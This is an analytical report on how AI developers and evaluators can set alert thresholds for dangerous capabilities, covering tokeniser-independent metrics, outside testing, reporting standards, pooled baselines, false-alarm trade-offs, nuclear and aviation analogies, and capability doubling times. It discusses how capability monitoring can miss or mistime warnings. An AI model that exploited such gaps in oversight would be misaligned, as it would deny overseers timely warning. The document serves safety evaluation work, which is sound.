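Suppose two models predict a text of 1,000 bytes (roughly 1,000 English letters) equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 200 for each model. Alder's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, produces 250 tokens, so its model has a log-perplexity, or average per token, of 0.80. Birch's tokeniser produces 200 longer tokens, each harder to guess, so its model has a log-perplexity of 1.00. On OpenAI's graph, a gap of that size separates GPT-3.5 from models with striking new abilities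 in mathematics and cybersecurity.

Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N \times L}{B \times \ln 2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $L$ is the log-perplexity and $B$ is the number of bytes. The factor $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms into bits. Both models get 0.29, as they should.

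Scores are hard to compare if the companies measure different texts, because some texts are easier to predict than others. OpenAI's test set is a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained on a lot of code may do well on this test set without being more capable in general. OpenAI similarly says that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of their training data.

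Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* compares base models in bits per byte on separate collections of code, questions and answers, science and mathematics. Readers can therefore see when a model is strong in only one field. Other companies would still have to use the same collections for their scores to be comparable.

Microsoft then compared its model MAI-2 Base directly with an OpenAI model. MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described as close to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement quoted in thezvi, Suleyman said the numbers were comparable because Microsoft's model uses OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use the test set. The scores did not need to be converted because the text and the tokens were the same for both models.

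Suleyman called this access "a special case", and he expects companies to need bits per byte and different test sets in future. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports his view that companies' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI is unlikely to give its code to every rival, and each new recipient raises the chance that the text ends up in training data. An independent body could hold a common text instead, but it would need access to every company's base models.

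### One outside tester

For ordinary capability tests, the most direct remedy is for one organisation to test every company's models with the same harness, budget and grading rules. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models from several companies. Outside testing of Mythos Preview illustrates the benefit. A tester that Anthropic doesn't name ran the model on private cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic could not have established that from its own models' results.

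But a common harness can favour some models over others. OpenAI trained Sol to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes that reasoning may lower Sol's score more than the score of a model trained differently. A tester can run both the common harness and the developer's recommended one, as ARC Prize does, but then has two scores to interpret. The tester also depends on the developer for access. The cyber tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and limited time restricted the number of experiments in separate tests of AI research.

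Confidentiality can limit what an outside tester publishes. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unfiltered reasoning and to a version without safeguards, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

### Reporting standards and secret questions

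If companies keep running their own tests, they can at least report how they ran them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for these reports, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report gets one point, half a point or none for each criterion. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks.

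| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which scores would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Test and grading | How many questions the model answered, how graders scored them, and any changes to the original test |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards, tools, prompts and limits on time or tokens |
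| Model's performance | Average or best score, number of runs, uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they did, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, what would prove it wrong, and any notable disagreements |

McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI changed a test of biology protocols from multiple choice to open questions to make it harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement, but another company's score on the multiple-choice version would no longer be comparable with OpenAI's. Safeguards also complicate comparisons. In two chemical and biological tests, an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, so a reader can't assume that safeguards lowered a score.

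STREAM judges only the reporting, so a poor test with a thorough description can get full marks. Following the standard also doesn't make two scores comparable. If Alder reports five attempts and Birch fifty, readers know they shouldn't pool the results, but they still have no common figure for comparing them. The standard would be most useful for deciding which results belong in a pooled baseline.

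Developers can't publish everything, because a realistic question about biological weapons may itself help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let a developer withhold hazardous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the report. Readers then have to trust this reviewer. If Alder and Birch use different reviewers, perhaps in different countries, the reviewers may not know whether the two secret tests are equally hard.

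One trusted institution could keep the questions secret and use them to test every company's models. But sending questions to a model on the developer's servers risks revealing them to the developer. Publishing the questions would let everyone check them, but would also create the leaks that make scores unreliable. The tester could retire questions and write new ones, as long as some stay in use long enough to link the old scores to the new.

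### Reference models

Developers can also test the same older model alongside their own. Suppose this reference model scores 40% with Alder's harness and 60% with Birch's. If Alder's new model scores 58% and Birch's 70%, Birch appears to be ahead, but Alder's model is 18 points above the reference and Birch's only 10. Much of Birch's lead may come from an easier test.

The correction works only if an easier test helps the reference model and the new one about equally, and the ARC-AGI-3 results give reason to doubt that it does. If the scores are treated as success rates, the better settings multiplied Sol's odds of success by about four, and the adapter multiplied Astra's by about forty at maximum effort. The comparisons used different sets of games, so they don't prove that stronger models gain more, but they suggest that developers should use several reference models of different strengths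 instead of one.

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had each run their own safety tests on the other's public models that summer. The tests covered areas such as hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks, not dangerous capabilities, but they showed that rivals can exchange tests. Dangerous-capability tests would be harder to exchange fairly, because a company can remove the safeguards from its own model but normally gets a rival's model with safeguards in place. Refusals could then make the rival's model look less capable.

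### Changes within one company

Scores can also be hard to compare with a developer's own baseline, because companies change their tests. In the code-speeding task described earlier, Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to forty. The change of harness moved Claude Opus 4.6 from just below 200-fold to well above 300-fold. Opus 4.5 had reached 252-fold with the standard harness, so Anthropic's own record could show either a decline or a large gain between the two models, depending on which Opus 4.6 result it used.

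Anthropic also found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and warned that its corrected scores might not match those it had published before. Anyone who compared a new model with the old figures could have mistaken the grading correction for an improvement in hacking ability. The company ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, so its results aren't directly comparable with scores on the full set either. It gave Mythos Preview 10 trials per task and the older models 30, but this had little effect on the comparison because it reported the success rate of a single attempt, which extra trials make more precise without raising.

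OpenAI's perplexity figures may contain a similar break. thezvi notes a concern that the company may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have scored about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and enough to hide some real progress.

A developer that changes its harness or grading can keep its scores comparable over time by retesting its older models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. An outside tester could do the same for the whole industry if companies gave it access to their older models. Without retests, a developer should start a new series of scores after such a change and reset its alert threshold.

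## How many results a baseline needs

Retesting gives a developer a consistent series of scores, but usually a short one. A company that has tested four models in the same way has only three jumps between successive models, too few to tell reliably whether it usually gains 5 points or 15. The industry has produced many more jumps, so the industry average is steadier, but it may be wrong for that company.

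In the data from *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), Google's models gained 1.15 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for every point they gained on a software engineering benchmark. DeepSeek's models gained only 0.23. An average of the two rates would be badly wrong for both companies. But each company's rate came from only 4 to 10 releases, so one unusual model could change it considerably.

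Companies are also strong in different fields. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that developers improve more in categories where they lag behind competitors, but still keep their particular strengths. A company that is behind on cyber tests may therefore make a larger jump there than its own record suggests, and one that has long been strong in biology may keep beating an industry average that doesn't adjust for that strength.

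### Blending the two baselines

Statisticians have a standard way to combine a short record with a larger pool, called partial pooling. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a tutorial on statistical methods, describes it as a middle course between one estimate for everybody and a separate estimate for each group. The developer's own average gets the weight

$$w = \frac{n}{n + s^2/t^2}$$

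and the industry average gets the rest. Here $n$ is the number of jumps the developer has made, $s$ is the standard deviation of jumps within a developer, and $t$ is the standard deviation of the developers' long-run averages. If jumps vary a lot, three of them reveal little about a company's usual pace, so its own record gets less weight. If companies differ widely from one another, the industry average is a poor guide and the company's record gets more.

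In an invented example, the industry's models gain an average of 6 points over their predecessors, and a company called Cedar has released models that scored 20, 32, 38 and 56. Cedar's three jumps are 12, 6 and 18 points, which average 12. If $s$ is 6 and $t$ is 4, then $w = 3/(3 + 36/16) = 0.57$, and the blended average is $0.57 \times 12 + 0.43 \times 6 = 9.4$ points.

Cedar's own average would get a weight of 0.31 with only one jump and 0.82 with ten. A developer with no record would start from the industry average and gradually move towards its own.

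To set an alert limit, Cedar needs to forecast its next jump and allow for error. Even if Cedar knew its long-run average exactly, the next jump would vary around that average with a variance of $s^2 = 36$. The estimate of the average is also uncertain, and how uncertain depends on the baseline. Each limit in the table is two standard deviations above the expected jump.

| Baseline | Expected jump | Variance of the forecast | Standard deviation | Alert limit |
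|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's own | 12 | $s^2 + s^2/n = 48$ | 6.9 | 25.9 |
| Pooled | 6 | $s^2 + t^2 = 52$ | 7.2 | 20.4 |
| Blended | 9.4 | $s^2 + (1-w)t^2 = 42.9$ | 6.5 | 22.5 |

A jump of 23 points would set off an alert under the pooled and blended rules, but not under Cedar's own rule. The blended forecast has the smallest standard deviation because it uses the most information.

The table makes Cedar's own baseline look better than it is, because it assumes that $s$ is known. A company that refuses to use anyone else's data has to estimate $s$ from its own three jumps. If jumps follow a normal distribution, this raises the chance that an ordinary jump exceeds the two-standard-deviation limit from 2.3% to 9%. To bring the chance back to 2.3%, Cedar would have to set its limit about 4.5 estimated standard deviations above its average, at roughly 43 points. A limit that high would hardly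 ever trigger an alert. So even a company that trusts only its own average has good reason to use others' data to estimate the spread.

Which baseline is most cautious depends on how Cedar uses it. Cedar's own record is the most lenient limit on surprising jumps, because it leads the company to expect large gains. When Cedar uses the same forecast to set its safety buffer, its own record gives the earliest warning, because the buffer has to allow for a larger jump. Suppose an analysis of harm has put the critical level at a score of 90. To leave room for a jump at the upper limit of the forecast, Cedar would need an alert threshold of 64 with its own baseline, 67 or 68 with the blended one and 70 with the pooled one.

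### Models that share their origins

The formula counts Cedar's three jumps as three independent results, but successive models often use the same training data, methods and even the same base model. If a good base model raised the scores of several releases, the jumps in those releases reflect a single success.

A simple correction reduces $n$ to an effective number of results:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

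where $r$ is the correlation between the jumps' deviations from the company's long-run average. If $r$ is 0.5, Cedar's three jumps count as only 1.5. The weight on its own record falls from 0.57 to 0.40, and the blended average from 9.4 to 8.4. With only three jumps, though, Cedar could not measure the correlation reliably and would have to make a judgement from what it knew about how it built the models.

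The jumps also share test results. Each middle score ends one jump and starts the next, so an error in that score that inflates one jump shrinks the other. Cedar's average jump, $(56 - 20)/3 = 12$, therefore depends only on the first and last scores. If testers scored the first model 6 points too low, the average jump was really 10, and the error can't be corrected using the two middle scores.

Other data has the same problem. In *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Gemini models as tutors, experts rated each system several times. The study used a hierarchical model, the type behind partial pooling, so that repeated ratings by the same person would not make the result seem too certain. METR (2026) handles similar tasks more simply in its time-horizon tests, which have about 230 tasks in about 80 families. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of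 16 tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones. A developer could weight results from models built from one base in the same way.

Pooled results, too, contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. A pool of 200 models from ten developers provides only ten observations of how developers differ, and an estimate of $t$ from ten averages would typically be off by nearly a quarter. Developers also build on one another's open models and published methods, so their results are not fully independent. Some datasets count the same model more than once, at different settings.

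### What fits real results

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give a rough idea of how $s$ and $t$ compare in practice. They studied the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They divided the variation in scores into the effects of computing power, industry-wide progress, the company, and factors particular to each model.

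Depending on which models Mertens and colleagues included, the company accounted for 14% to 34% of the variation and the individual model for 32% to 47%. If those shares stand in for $t^2$ and $s^2$, the ratio $s^2/t^2$ is between about 1 and 3.5, compared with 2.25 in Cedar's example. A record of three results would then get a weight between about 0.46 and 0.75. This is a loose comparison, because they analysed scores, not jumps, and the models are now old. Still, it gives little support for using only one of the two baselines.

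The same data show how widely one company's models can vary. Even after adjusting for company and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient at turning computing power into test scores as those at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues also found that a tenfold increase in training computation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. A developer about to begin a much larger training run could include this effect in its forecast. The jump in score might then no longer be surprising, but the model would be just as capable, so the adjustment is appropriate for detecting unexplained progress but not for judging danger.

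METR has direct evidence that pooling can improve an estimate. To calculate a time horizon, it fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each model normally has its own slope. METR tried giving all models one common slope, then tested how well the curves predicted a model's results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The common slope predicted these results better than every alternative METR tested. METR concluded that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighed the benefit.

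The common slope would have lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8. This one statistical choice would therefore determine whether an alert set at 10 hours went off. But the result concerns the shape of a curve, which may well be similar for all models, so it doesn't show that all developers should share one expected pace of progress.

*AI Cartography* (2026) comes closer to Cedar's problem because its hierarchical analysis of benchmark scores includes each model's contributor as a level. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted another hierarchical model to 29,923 test runs on nine benchmarks. The runs came from 54 models, counting GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort separately, and 13 harnesses. Partial pooling let the researchers use results from combinations with more data to stabilize their estimates for the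 others.

The study measured the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. But within a benchmark, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10, because too few harnesses had been tried. A company in a similar position would get more from running its models under varied conditions than from writing another thousand questions.

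Hardy and colleagues also warn that partial pooling can't make up for missing links in the data. If Alder and Birch have no model or task in common, a hierarchical model will still produce a comparison between them, but the comparison will rest on the statistician's starting assumptions.

### How uncertain one result can be

Even a baseline with enough models may fail if each measurement is too uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, a range that would cover about 15 months of progress even if time horizons doubled every four months.

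The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures to show where its abilities end. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour estimate predates March 3, when METR corrected a statistical mistake.

Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. Leaving out the public tasks lowers it from 12 hours to just over 7. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its record was now strictly better. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper. Trends can be just as sensitive to such choices. Changing the breakpoint alone more than doubled Anthropic's slope ratio for Mythos Preview.

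The interval doesn't cover every source of error either. METR bases a task's length on the time people need for it, or on an estimate when nobody has completed it. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. By one of METR's calculations, correcting for this noise could reduce the time horizons of the best models by around 30%, with a plausible range from no reduction to 60%.

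Adding tasks helps when they are the right length. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But very long tasks are expensive. Lee calculates that paying one person to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR might not find anyone willing to do it. For now, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so an alert threshold of 40 hours on this test would be of little use.

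A comparison between two models can still be useful when each score has a wide interval, because both models attempt largely the same tasks and an unusually easy set raises both scores. A developer whose alert is based on jumps needs the uncertainty of the difference between the scores, which it can estimate directly by recalculating both on the same random selections of tasks.

### Twenty tests at once

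A limit two standard deviations above the expected jump gives a false alarm on about 2.3% of ordinary jumps, if they follow a normal distribution. That is acceptable for one test, but developers run many. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.977^{20}$, or 37%. A developer that released three models a year and ran 20 tests on each would have a false alarm in most years.

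Real test results are correlated, because a generally better model tends to improve on many tests at once. False alarms therefore cluster, and the chance of at least one is lower than 37%. Several simultaneous alerts are also weaker evidence than they seem, since one flaw in the harness could cause them all.

Cedar can estimate how many real breakthroughs a higher limit would miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that breakthroughs worth investigating produce a jump of 25 points on average, with the same standard deviation as the blended forecast.

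| Blended alert limit | False alarms per test | At least one in 20 independent tests | Breakthroughs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.0 (one standard deviation) | 16% | 97% | 8% |
| 22.5 (two) | 2.3% | 37% | 35% |
| 29.1 (three) | 0.1% | 3% | 73% |

The best limit depends on how common breakthroughs are and how much worse a missed breakthrough is than a false alarm. If 10 of every 1,000 test results come from breakthroughs, the two-standard-deviation limit gives about 23 false alarms and misses between three and four of the breakthroughs. Lowering the limit to one standard deviation adds about 135 false alarms and catches between two and three more breakthroughs. That is worthwhile if a missed breakthrough is more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

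If a false alarm takes two weeks of expert testing, 50 times that is about two years. Missing a model that later helped with a serious attack would easily be worse than losing that much testing time. But most missed breakthroughs would not lead to an attack, and nobody knows how common they are. The calculation is still useful because a developer has to state these assumptions to do it, instead of choosing two standard deviations out of habit.

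A developer can respond differently to different alerts. A result that crosses the lower limit could prompt a day of checking for leaked questions or a changed harness, and one that crosses the higher limit could prompt a full assessment with outside experts. Most false alarms would then take a day to handle instead of two weeks.

### Alert lines for airlines and nuclear plants

Aviation regulators use graded alerts of this kind. *Alert levels calculation*, from the United Nations civil aviation agency (ICAO), sets three alert lines for a safety indicator at one, two and three standard deviations above its average in the preceding period. In its worked example, the yearly rates are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the lines for the next year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

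ICAO's sample chart shows a combined accident rate, but the same rule can apply to one company, which is in effect how a developer's own baseline would work. The TCAA, Tanzania's aviation regulator, gives the example of the monthly rate of serious incidents in one operator's fleet, with alert lines at the same three distances and a reset every year or two.

An airline that resets its lines every one or two years has 12 or 24 monthly results, whereas Cedar has three jumps. With only four results, ICAO's formula sets the line too low because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the average and slightly understates the spread. If rates varied randomly around a stable average, the fifth year's rate would cross the two-standard-deviation line about 11% of the time.

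An airline's incident rate should also stay level or fall, so a rise is a sign of trouble. AI developers expect test scores to rise, so the closest equivalent to an incident rate is the size of each increase.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines industry data with an analysis of harm. It monitors power plants with performance indicators such as the number of unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns (scrams). Each indicator has up to four colour bands. Green requires no extra oversight, white may lead to some, yellow leads to specific action by the NRC, and red means an unacceptable loss of safety margin.

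NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) explains that staff used data from the whole industry to set the line between green and white. They looked at the highest value each plant had recorded and chose a line that kept about 95% of plants in the green band. They decided against using the average plus two standard deviations because a few very poor performers could push that line too high.

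The same problem could affect a pooled alert for AI. Suppose nine developers' latest jumps are 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 points. A limit set at the average plus two standard deviations would be about 8. If a tenth developer makes a jump of 30, the limit rises to about 23, which makes the rule much more lenient for everyone else. A limit set so that only the top tenth of developers exceed it would stay just above 8. But it would always mark some developers as unusual, even when all of them are far from dangerous.

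The NRC's staff set the higher lines using models of how accidents happen. They put the line between white and yellow at the point where a worsening indicator would raise the estimated frequency of core damage by 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and the line between yellow and red where the increase would be 1 in 10,000. They also checked the industry-based line against these models and found that reaching it would add less than 1 in 100,000.

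AI developers could copy this arrangement, setting an alert threshold from industry data and a critical level from an analysis of harm. But they have nothing as good as the NRC's accident models, and even those models didn't work for every indicator. In some cases the estimated risk hardly changed when an indicator got much worse. The NRC then based the lines on existing operating limits or professional judgement, or left out the higher bands.

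Risk models can also produce thresholds that have no practical use. The original proposal set the red line for unplanned scrams at more than 25 in 7,000 hours of operation. In a vote published by the NRC (1999), a commissioner objected that, by the staff's own account, no plant could realistically reach that number, and asked for meaningful thresholds.

Supporters of developer-specific baselines would recognise another limitation of common thresholds. The NRC acknowledges that the same indicator value can correspond to quite different risks at different plants, because their equipment and operations differ. It replaced one common indicator, which measured how often safety systems were out of service, with an index that takes more account of risk.

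The NRC could also test its indicators on 17 plants that it had already rated in other ways. The indicators generally separated superior plants from poor ones but were less effective at identifying average ones. Some of the poor plants had design faults or other problems that no indicator covered, and the NRC relied on inspections to find those.

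## What faster progress and a growing number of models do to each approach

AI models improve within months, and companies release more of them every year, so an alert threshold that gave ample warning last year may give hardly any now. By comparison, a regulator can leave a nuclear plant's alert threshold in place for a long time because the plant changes little from year to year. How quickly an AI threshold stops giving enough warning depends on whether it was based on an analysis of harm, the developer's own record or the industry's record.

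### The alert level when ability keeps doubling

The earlier formula subtracted the expected gain from the critical score, which works when scores rise by about the same number of points each time. But time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that models can complete, have doubled at roughly regular intervals, so the safety buffer has to be a ratio.

Suppose a developer tests its best model every $T$ months and needs $R$ months to respond to an alert. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert level $A$. Nothing happens until the next test, and the response then takes another $R$ months. If ability doubles every $d$ months, the developer's best model will by then be $2^{(T+R)/d}$ times as capable as the one that narrowly missed the alert. To keep it below the critical level $K$, the developer needs

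$$A \le \frac{K}{2^{(T+R)/d}}$$

Measurement error lowers the alert level further. If a model's true ability could be $m$ times its measured ability, the developer also has to divide the alert level by $m$.

Suppose the critical level is a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, and the developer tests every three months and needs three months to respond. The 40-hour figure is only an illustration, as nobody has shown that severe harm begins there. The alert level then depends on how long the time horizon takes to double, and published estimates of that differ a good deal.

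In its original data on models from 2019 to 2025, METR found a doubling time of about seven months. With the larger task set it introduced in January 2026, it found a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. From METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculated 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives a figure of four months and adds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

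The last column of the table divides by 2.3, the ratio of the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 to its central estimate.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Alert level | Alert level with measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 23.8 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 22.1 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 16.5 hours | 7.2 hours |
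| 4 months | AISI, from METR's data | 14.1 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 2.9 months | METR, models since 2024 | 9.5 hours | 4.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, would set off the alert in every row if the developer allowed for measurement error, but only in the last row if the developer ignored it.

These rates come from different tasks, and AISI's are for 80% success while METR's are for 50%. A developer should use the doubling time from the same test it uses to set the alert. Each rate is also based on few models, though that matters less than the choice of trend. When AISI left out one model at a time, its 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months, which would put the alert level between about 14 and 17 hours.

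A developer could also leave the alert where it is and work faster. With an alert at 22 hours, the developer has six months before a model reaches 40 hours if the doubling time is seven months, 3.4 months if it is four months, and 2.5 months if it is 2.9 months. The work can be sped up only to a point. METR says a single time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and building safeguards takes longer.

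A developer could also test after a fixed amount of progress instead of a fixed number of months. If it tests whenever it expects a 50% gain, growth between tests stays about the same however fast progress is. With three months to respond, the alert level would be about 16 hours at a doubling time of four months and 13 hours at 2.9 months, so the faster trend lowers it much less than it does with tests at fixed intervals. The developer needs a way to notice the 50% gain, such as a quick test that it can run every week.

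Supporters of harm-based thresholds consider these problems manageable. Faster progress lowers the alert level but not the critical level, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital is no less dangerous when better models exist.

### Whose growth rate to use

The formula needs a doubling time, and here the two baselines compete again. A developer can use the industry's or its own.

Anthropic's record in 2026 is a good argument for using each developer's own baseline. In early September the company still saw no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-specified tasks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to reach that conclusion. Infobae's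 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that number very uncertain.

Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. A pooled baseline built from public models would therefore have shown this acceleration late, if at all.

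Suppose a developer had set its alert at 14 hours when the time horizon was doubling every four months, and the doubling time then fell to two months. The buffer of one and a half doublings would last three months instead of six. A model just below the alert at one test could have a successor at the critical level by the next test, which would leave no time to respond. The developer would need to lower the alert to 5 hours to restore the six-month buffer.

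METR's finding is not a firm basis for such a change, however. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The index also measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. And progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like a speed-up.

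Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate progress on real work. He finds that the length of research task AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's data suggest faster progress at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate in that range more than doubled in seven months. Naam is probably right that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's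 test, but it is less clear that they are improving slowly.

A cautious developer would use the faster of its own growth rate and the industry's, because overestimating the rate leads to some unnecessary assessments, while underestimating it may mean finding out about a dangerous model too late.

### Twenty per cent at a time

Faster progress often comes with more frequent releases, which can undermine a rule that compares each model only with its predecessor. Suppose a developer examines any model whose time horizon is at least 50% longer than its predecessor's. Five updates that each add 20% would multiply the time horizon by $1.2^5$, or about 2.5, without triggering an alert. A time horizon of 16 hours would grow to 39.8 hours, just short of the illustrative critical level.

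| Model | Time horizon | Gain over predecessor | Gain over the 16-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.0 hours | | |
| Update 1 | 19.2 hours | 20% | 20% |
| Update 2 | 23.0 hours | 20% | 44% |
| Update 3 | 27.6 hours | 20% | 73% |
| Update 4 | 33.2 hours | 20% | 107% |
| Update 5 | 39.8 hours | 20% | 149% |

Steps of this size are realistic. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 19% a month, so a company that released a model every month would never set off the alert. A company that improved just as fast but released a model every three months would gain 68% each time and always set it off, so the alert depends more on the release schedule than on the rate of progress.

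The remedy is to compare each update with the last model that the developer fully assessed, as Google's framework does. In the table, update 3 would then trigger an alert.

Even with a fixed reference, an alert can come too late, because the developer will want to replace the reference after each full assessment. If the 27.6-hour model becomes the new reference, the next alert requires 41.5 hours. Update 5 falls just short of that, so the alert comes only at update 6, which reaches 47.8 hours, well past the critical level. The rule therefore also needs an absolute alert level, which must come from an analysis of harm.

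A rolling baseline for growth rates drifts in the same way. If a developer always compares its pace over the past year with the year before, and that pace doubles, the ratio is 2 in the first year and 1 in the second, although its models are still improving twice as fast as before the doubling. METR avoided this by comparing Anthropic's current pace with its pace over a fixed period, from March 2024 to October 2025.

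### When the whole industry moves

Pooled baselines drift for a different reason. A rule that flags the top tenth of models flags 5 out of 50 and 20 out of 200, however dangerous the models are. With 50 models, the rule makes five developers do unnecessary work if every model is harmless, and it misses 45 models if all of them can help with a serious attack.

Adding models that pose no danger can also move the line. Suppose 150 small, weak models join the original 50. The rule now flags the 20 strongest of the original models instead of 5, although none of the 15 newly flagged models has changed.

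A rising average is more worrying because it can hide a real danger. Suppose the industry's average time horizon is 5 hours, the agreed alert level is four times the average, or 20 hours, and an analysis of harm has placed the critical level at 40 hours. If the average doubles every four months, as everyone expected, the alert level reaches 40 hours after four months, which removes the buffer below the critical level, and 80 hours after eight. At eight months, a 40-hour model would have only twice the average time horizon and would not trigger the alert, even though it had reached the critical level.

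Freezing the pooled baseline, as METR's template does, stops this drift but leaves somebody with more and more models to assess.

### Counting the models above a threshold

The best forecasts of how many models a threshold will catch are for thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Regulators use compute to decide which models need attention, although it doesn't measure dangerous ability. It also shows clearly how fixed and moving thresholds differ. Epoch AI found only two models above $10^{23}$ operations in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone.

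In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of models above each of several thresholds up to 2028. They started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold each year, and estimated how much developers would use to train models they release. They then divided that amount among large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. When they tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, all the true counts fell within its 90% intervals.

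One forecast puts the number of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The EU's AI Act uses that threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. For models above $10^{26}$ operations, the forecast range is 45 to 148.

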